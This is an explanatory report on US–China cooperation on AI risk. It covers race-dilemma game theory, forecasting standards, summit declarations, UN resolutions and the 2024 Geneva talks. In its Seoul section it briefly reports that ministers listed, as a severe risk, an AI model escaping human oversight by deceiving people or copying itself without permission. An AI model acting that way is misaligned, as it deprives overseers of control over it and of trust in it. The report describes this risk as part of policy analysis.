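# US–China cooperation on AI risk: what was predicted and what was agreed

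## What counts as cooperation on AI risk, and when can a prediction of it be scored?

US–China cooperation on AI risk means the talks, undertakings and agreements through which the two governments try to contain dangers from artificial intelligence that threaten both countries. The countries' presidents first took up AI in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their Beijing and Washington meetings produced, among other things, an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

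Since about 2009, some people who think about AI risk have predicted that the US and China would reach an agreement on it, and others that they never would. Whether any of them was right depends on what counts as cooperation and how precisely they worded their predictions.

### The dangers, and why these two states

One danger is misuse by third parties, such as a terrorist group turning somebody else's AI system into a weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who fear that AI could help states or non-state actors invent new biological weapons. A pathogen could spread from the country the attacker targeted to the country that trained the model.

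Another is loss of control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses the phrase for a situation where people can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system, even when it acts in ways nobody intended. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

Military escalation through machine error is the danger closest to older arms-race fears. Automation shortens the time officials have to decide in a crisis, and Rendall and colleagues add that officials may rely too heavily on systems that miss things a human would grasp, or that an adversary has learned to manipulate. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a nuclear launch. They also concede that delegating to machines could make some decisions more rational, so it is not certain whether automation raises or lowers the risk.

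Many countries have a stake in AI risk, but the United States and China are the two leading AI powers. A limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that left out either country would therefore leave out a leading developer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) justifies using a model with only two players because the computing infrastructure and talent for superintelligence are concentrated in so few places. Having few players may also help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) draws on older work on international cooperation to argue that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few.

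Some in the US instead treat AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who cite both, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### The race dilemma

Suppose each government can either restrain its most dangerous AI development or race ahead. Katzke and Futerman put illustrative numbers on the four outcomes, where a higher number is better for the country concerned. (Their printed table makes sense only if one reads the column player's number first; the version here labels each.)

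| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Washington does best to match what it expects Beijing to do. If Beijing holds back, Washington gets 10 by holding back too, rather than 2 by racing. If Beijing races, Washington gets 1 by racing, rather than 0 by holding back. The same is true for Beijing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither side can gain by changing course alone. Both governments much prefer mutual restraint, but they may still end up racing because each fears being the only one to hold back.

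Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a Stag Hunt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) takes the example from Rousseau. A group of men can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but one may still leave his post only because he suspects that another is about to.

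Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains itself. With the numbers above, restraint has an expected value of 10*p*, and racing has an expected value of 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11%. If the payoff for restraining alone is −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 21/29, about 72%. Both sides still rank the outcomes in the same order, with mutual restraint the best, but a government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should now race. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the problem, and this example supports his view.

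Some people think the situation is instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing while the other holds back. If the 2 in the table were a 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, contains a case of this kind about autonomous weapons. The state that accelerates while its rival keeps to limits gains a decisive edge in the air, which it ranks first. Mutual limits are a good outcome but rank second.

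Which game the two governments are in depends largely on how much they think winning is worth. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence risks war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, and that these risks make even a solo race unattractive. They also show how a government could decide to race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It would then build, because building carries the lower risk. An agreement would matter because it could lower the chance that China builds.

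Roussel and colleagues map the possibilities more systematically. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, varies the gap between the two countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and the perceived cost of losing control. It assumes that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations emerge:

- Both sides pause because catastrophe looks so costly.
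- Both sides race because each fears the other's head start more than it fears ruin; this dominates when the two are nearly level.
- Either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable, as in the table above.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

So a clear lead for one side does not settle the matter by itself, since the leader's caution can be the laggard's chance.

Verification, or checking that the other party keeps an agreement, reduces the risk of restraining alone, because a government that detects cheating early can restart its own programme before it has lost much. Gan tries to calculate how long that protection lasts. In the paper's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. During a mutual pause, though, both countries go on adding chips, so by month 24 a secret programme could catch up in under six months.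 A shorter warning time calls for closer monitoring, which costs more. With the example's numbers, both sides benefit from the agreement until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan presents these figures as outputs of a scenario, not as estimates. The model counts only the resources used for monitoring and leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which some scholars consider the main reason arms control is rare.

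### Six levels of commitment

In the table, cooperation means that both sides actually hold back. People also use the word for much of what governments do short of that. The scale below separates six things the word can cover, each with an example from nuclear or biological arms control.

| Level | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared declaration | Governments put their names to a common statement of principle | In January 2022 the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France affirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must ever fight one |
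| Official talks | Officials meet to discuss the subject on behalf of their governments | American and Soviet negotiators opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki in November 1969 |
| Bilateral political commitment | The two governments publicly undertake to do or avoid something, without legal force | In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other |
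| Working incident channel | A line for urgent messages exists and the two sides can use it | Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 |
| Treaty | An agreement binds the states in international law | The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons |
| Verified limits | The parties accept a ceiling or a ban and can check each other's compliance | The American–Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles let each side's inspectors visit the other's sites |

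States need not pass through these levels in order. The hotline came six years before the arms limitation talks. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty with no inspection system, and the 1998 undertaking on targeting was made without a treaty or any practical way to check it.

The levels also act on different parts of the dilemma. A declaration or a political commitment can at most raise each side's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back (*p* in the calculation above). Katzke and Futerman class a public promise as a relatively weak device for this, because a government that breaks it loses credibility and perhaps little else. An incident channel helps the two sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Only verified limits reduce what a government stands to lose by restraining itself while its rival cheats, and only if it learns of the cheating in time to respond.

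### Who speaks, and who reports

Many meetings between Americans and Chinese on AI involve no government. *Peace Terms*, a glossary from the United States Institute of Peace, defines Track I diplomacy as formal discussions, typically between high-level political and military leaders. Track II means unofficial dialogue among people such as academics, former officials and staff of non-governmental organisations, who can talk more freely because what they say binds nobody. Track II meetings on AI also include scientists and company employees. In Track 1.5 meetings, these people are joined by serving officials, who take part informally.

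Only Track I meetings count as official talks on the scale above. A Track II group may contribute by drafting a text that governments later adopt, but a statement signed by scientists from both countries does not show that either government has agreed to anything.

Even official meetings leave an uncertain record, because each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout. According to the Chinese readout of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its version when The Straits Times ran *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on China's state news agency, attributes the AI passage to Xi alone, who said the two countries *should* coordinate against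 safety risks and keep AI under human control. A joint pledge would be a political commitment but a proposal by one president is not, so whether a prediction of such a commitment came true can depend on which account is used.

### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction can be scored if it names an event, gives a date and states any conditions. Metaculus is a platform where the public forecasts world events, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask writers to define their terms, name the period in question and apply a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The test is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event took place. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "decline" means. Metaculus suggests breaking it into questions that pass, such as whether the United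 States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. The written rules that decide the answer are called resolution criteria, and Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check that a question's headline claims neither more nor less than its criteria do. For example, a headline about "an AI treaty" would mislead people who quoted it if the criteria accepted a joint press statement.

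A forecast that gives its probability in words can be read in different ways, and it cannot be given a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that when participants in a forecasting workshop put a number on "a fair chance", their answers ran from 15% to 75%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the broad categories of ordinary speech made them less accurate. That is evidence against a defence foreign-policy experts often give for using words, that numbers would add arbitrary detail.

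A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, such as "There is a 10% chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting frontier AI before 2030." A recommendation is a claim about what somebody ought to do. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States prioritise unilateral and cooperative safety efforts, and no later event could prove them wrong in the way it could prove a forecaster wrong. This is also true of recommendations that include dates. "Plan A", published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. If 2029 passes without a deal, the group will not have made a false prediction. Roussel and colleagues show when a pause would serve each state's interest, but that is not a prediction that governments will act on that interest.

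A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event only if another happens, such as the chance of a deal if one side has a clear lead. If no clear lead ever appears, the forecast can't be scored, even if the two countries sign a deal anyway. People often quote such forecasts without the condition. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a deal at 60% given a clear lead and 10% without one, and thinks a clear lead is 20% likely. The overall chance of a deal is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%, but the figure likely to reach the headlines is 60%. The condition also has to be defined. In Gan's example, the leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, but the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If a "clear lead" means at least nine months, the leader has one by the second measure but not the first.

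A prediction made at the start of 2023 that "the two powers will cooperate on AI" by the end of November 2026 would have come true on different dates depending on what counts as cooperation. If a shared declaration is enough, it came true in November 2023, when both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. If official talks are required, it came true in May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva. If a bilateral political commitment is required, it came true in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

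The prediction is harder to score if cooperation means an incident channel. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set one up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but that doesn't mean the channel is working yet. If cooperation means a treaty or verified limits, the prediction is false, because neither government had announced either and the Shenzhen summit ended without a major breakthrough. With an earlier deadline of the end of 2023, the prediction is true only if a declaration counts as cooperation.

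## What have both governments signed in multilateral settings since 2023?

Since 2023 the United States and China have both backed several multilateral texts on AI, and each has stayed out of some that the other supported. The table lists the main ones in order. Where only one government backed a text, the last column shows no commitment between them.

| Text | United States | China | Level of commitment between the two |
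|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Shared declaration |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Shared declaration |
| Statement on testing models, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Took part | Absent (not invited) | None |
| UN resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | Shared declaration |
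| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | Signed | Absent (not invited) | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | None |
| UN resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, July 2024 | Joined the consensus | Led | Shared declaration |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | None |
| Global Digital Compact, UN, September 2024 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Shared declaration |
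| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| UN resolution 79/325 on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Did not force a vote | Joined the consensus | Shared declaration at most |
| Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Shared declaration |

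None of these texts is binding under international law, and none limits what a government or a company may build. At a summit, a government usually joins by letting the host add its name to a published list, not by signing anything. The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution without a vote, which shows only that none of the 193 members objected strongly enough to force one. Co-sponsoring a rival's resolution is better evidence of agreement than not objecting to it.

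### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China attended, despite predictions that it would stay away. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States.

The participants agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed this risk to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their statement does not mention military AI.

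The passage bears on the race dilemma because fear of catastrophe weakens the case for racing. Both governments publicly accepted that a catastrophe was possible. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and the sentence is weak evidence of what either would do if it risked losing a lead.

The commitments are vaguer than the warning. The governments resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier AI, and to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on its risks through existing international forums. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own national policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not require anyone to test a model, report an accident or stop a training run. They set no deadlines but planned to meet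 again in 2024.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group that included the United States but not China went further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which Britain issued as chair, names ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments expected outside evaluators to test new models for dangers to national security and public safety before and after release. They also planned to share the results, when safe, with other countries where a company would deploy the model.

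*The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the organisers of the first two summits invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The testing statement came out of the leaders' session, so Beijing had no chance to accept or reject it. The statement leaves some room for China to join later, since the participants said they would look to bring in further countries. But it also describes governments working with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and few people in Washington would have put China in that category.

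South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva. On the first day, the leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, and China was again not invited. The text would have been awkward for Beijing anyway, because the leaders promised to promote "democratic values".

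The second day is better evidence of China's position because China attended the ministers' sessions, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign.

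The statement is far more specific than anything from Bletchley. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints it with the other Seoul texts. The ministers' examples of severe risks included a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. A threshold is a first step towards a limit because it marks the point at which a developer ought to act.

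The United States backed the ministers' statement, which goes further on frontier risk than any other summit text, but China didn't. It isn't clear why. The statement doesn't contain the phrase about democratic values, and Brazil, which had also joined the Bletchley Declaration, didn't sign either.

### One UN resolution each

In the UN General Assembly, each government supported a text that the other had written. The American draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had more than 50 co-sponsors on 11 March 2024, not including China. China had joined by the time the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote ten days later. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) counts China among 123 co-sponsors.

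The member states resolved to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in the service of the UN's development goals, and to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI. Much of the rest of the resolution encourages testing systems before deployment, labeling AI-generated content and letting users report faults. In its firmest provision, the resolution calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. It applies only to AI "in the non-military domain". Its preamble lists dangers such as discrimination, threats to privacy, accidents and malicious actors, but omits the catastrophic harm that both governments had acknowledged at Bletchley less than five months earlier.

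The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 sponsors and American support. It mainly aims to help developing countries acquire the skills, money and infrastructure to use AI. It mentions the risks of AI in general terms and does not cover military uses.

The two governments remained far apart even when they agreed on a text. In one clause, the Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day the text passed, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, criticised a rule the US Treasury had just proposed to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Lederer reports that China did not think American actions fostered an inclusive business environment. Washington could accept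 the clause because it changed nothing in American law. The passages on technology transfer do not limit export controls either, since they ask for transfers only "on mutually agreed terms", and a government can refuse to agree.

Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The Assembly supported something much narrower, a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation. The question of whether the UN should govern AI came up again a year later, under a different American president.

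### Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit in Paris took place in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. This time China signed the summit's statement and the United States did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries, and Britain was not among them either.

The Paris text was milder than the ministers' statement from Seoul. The signatories wanted AI to be "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", opposed market concentration and asked for a "global dialogue" on governance. They presented their priorities as a way to serve the public interest and close digital divides (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). A note at the top, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, limits the statement to civil uses. The priorities omit the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. A signature in Paris is therefore poor evidence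 that China had become more eager than the United States to contain frontier risks.

The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that Washington gave no immediate reason for refusing. Shortly before, Vice President JD Vance had given a speech at the summit in which he attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against co-operating with China. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him as saying that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also asked for international regimes that would foster AI. A government whose vice president warns against working with China at a summit China is attending is unlikely to sign an ambitious agreement with it. Britain, which also refused, cited national security and "global governance".

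A year later the United States was again among the endorsers. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, after the summit had closed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the number of endorsers at that point at 88, counting countries and organisations together.

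The wording explains how both governments could accept it. The endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives, all of them voluntary, including a charter on access to AI, a collection of tools for trustworthy AI and a network of scientific institutions. On security, they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the English version.

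At the 2026 New Delhi summit, the two governments agreed on a declaration that left out catastrophic AI risk, a subject on which they had agreed in 2023. The New Delhi declaration therefore does not count toward a prediction of a declaration on that risk.

### The military summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

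(A Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* has China outside the 2023 text as well. Press reports from The Hague at the time named China among the endorsers, so RSIS has the better account.)

The Call to Action was very general. In it, governments stressed that armed forces should use AI responsibly, within international law and without undermining international stability. The Blueprint was more practical and covered human oversight and risk assessment. China opted out of it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) says this was "likely for strategic reasons", though that is a guess about motives.

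In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a set of 20 principles on the day. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, thorough testing and, "where consistent with national security", the sharing of information about national oversight. The practical part of the text, REAIM (2026), begins by declaring that it is time to put the principles of the earlier documents into practice, but it only invites states and others to do so. More governments joined afterwards, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, still without the United States or China.

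Nobody has fully explained the American change of course. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in the week of the meeting, expected Washington to be less active than before. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Some observers suggested that the UN had taken over the subject, since the General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI since 2024. RSIS rejects this because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored those resolutions and meant them to complement the summits.

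Neither government had to give up a weapon to endorse any of the three texts. Even so, the principles that neither government signed covered subjects on which a military might later have to answer questions, such as who is responsible for a weapon and how a state oversees it. RSIS also notes that Pathways to Action, the A Coruña text, leaves out human control over the use of nuclear weapons. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep that control, and Biden and Xi had accepted the principle, without legal force, in Lima in November 2024.

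### Institutions on each side

At Bletchley both governments supported an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, but the network that followed did not include China. In Seoul the leaders' Statement of Intent set out an ambition to build a network "among key partners" through the government AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others were creating. According to the Korea Economic Institute, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced plans at the summit for the institutes to meet in San Francisco. They met there in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as the network's founding members. These were the participants in the Seoul Declaration, except that Kenya was included and Germany and Italy were not.

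Such a network can do technical work that is outside the scope of a summit declaration. Before their first meeting, the members jointly tested a model from Meta to find out whether institutes in different countries would get comparable results. Verifying an agreement between Washington and Beijing would require similar testing, and Chinese evaluators gained no experience of it here. In February 2025 several Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

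The United States objected more sharply to international governance during 2025. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which criticised burdensome regulation in international bodies and directed the government to counter Chinese influence there. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control and global governance. He repeated this in New Delhi, just before the United States endorsed the declaration.

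In the same week of September, though, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system for verification. This would have been a considerable change, because the convention has never had inspectors. But it would have used AI to police another technology without limiting AI itself.

Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China wanted to base it. Xi promoted the idea again at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that autumn, after Trump had left the country. Chinese officials presented the organisation as open to all and especially useful for developing countries, much as they had presented their UN resolution. The US administration had just ordered its officials to resist Chinese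 influence in existing organisations, so it was unlikely to join one based in Shanghai.

Both governments are also members of the UN, which adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus in September 2024, while Biden was still president. Member states agreed in the compact to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025, again without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects each year. They may not tell governments what to do, and their work excludes military AI. Governments can use the dialogue to compare policies but not to make rules. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

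The American position hardened when the Assembly appointed the panel. In February 2026 it approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, even though it has no authority over anybody and includes American scientists. Seven months later the same administration agreed to a bilateral dialogue on AI with China, so its objection in February was at least as much to the UN as a venue as to discussing AI with Beijing.

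## What did the Geneva talks of May 2024 achieve, and why did two years pass without a second round?

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, on 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers this in one sentence, in which the two leaders affirm "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks.

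The account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), also records an agreement to hold talks but does not mention AI risks. At the meeting, Xi named AI as an area of common interest, along with trade, agriculture and climate change. He also complained about American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and said that stifling China's technological progress was a way to contain the country.

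The presidents had agreed to talk about AI, but only Washington described the subject as AI risk. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in January 2024. Magnier's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reported that after the meeting the Americans hoped to start the AI talks in the spring.

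### Seven hours in Geneva

The officials met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. According to The Japan Times (2024), roughly nine from each side talked for seven hours. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, led the Americans with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese, according to a translation by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The rest of the American team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent people from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

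Washington set a narrow agenda for the talks. American officials said in a press call that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and did not expect any particular result (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). They ruled out joint research and said their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". They also planned to compare how the two countries define "risk" and "safety" (Han, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, 2024).

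Besides safety, the American delegation planned to raise concerns about the Chinese military's growing interest in AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). A senior official would not say whether the two sides might pledge to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

China announced a broader agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item left room for export controls, which the Americans had just said they would not negotiate.

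The two sides issued no joint text. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with the Chinese readout in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
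| Risk | The two sides compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management | The two sides shared views on risks and governance, and recognised that AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Global rules | Washington wants to keep building a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" against China in AI |
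| What next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government's readout included its own complaint and left out the other's. The Americans did not say what misuse they meant, though *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) mentions the AI in China's surveillance system. Neither readout names a specific danger that both sides wanted to prevent. The closest they came to a shared finding was that AI brings opportunities and risks, which both governments had already accepted in much stronger words at Bletchley.

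*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, draws on four attendees who described the meeting less politely. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls. The article does not identify all four or say which side they were on, and they were speaking two years later. But the Chinese readout supports their account on export controls.

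The Geneva talks were the first official talks on AI between the two governments, but they did not go beyond dialogue. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported no concrete decisions, though both governments said they were satisfied. Even Sullivan, who had reason to defend the talks, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that they did not produce significant results. He claims only that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

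Geneva may also have helped produce the statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima that November about human control over nuclear weapons, but the negotiation of that statement did not start there. Sullivan says it took more than a year. If so, work had begun by the time of the Woodside summit, six months before Geneva. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* nonetheless credits Geneva with the statement, and the White House presented the leaders' words on AI in Lima as building on the dialogue.

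In a remark quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested a different test of the talks: "whether they continue into the future". The two countries did not hold a second round for two years.

### A second round "at an appropriate time"

The Biden administration tried to arrange a second round. Sullivan met Wang outside Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and they agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). On 29 August Sullivan met Xi. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, they discussed how to carry out the Woodside commitments, including those on AI safety and risk.

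Sullivan and Wang had promised together that the commanders would speak and that the AI officials would meet again. The commanders spoke within two weeks, but the AI officials did not meet again under Biden. A general breakdown in relations can't explain why Sullivan and Wang kept only one of the two promises.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, Trump had already won the presidential election and Biden had two months left in office. Biden listed the AI talks among his achievements, saying "we have brought together our nations' experts". Xi said China was ready to work with the new administration to maintain communication, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024).

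The gap therefore has two parts, about eight months under Biden and about 16 under Trump before he and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold AI talks. The White House was asking for another round during the first part but mostly wasn't during the second, so a good explanation of one may not work for the other.

### The new administration and its AI Action Plan

A week after Geneva, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Trump's team never announced a suspension, but it did not schedule a meeting. Sullivan told The Times that during the transition he urged his successors to continue the dialogue, but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. The State Department post that Center had held also disappeared, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Three weeks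 into the new term, Vance warned in Paris against working with China.

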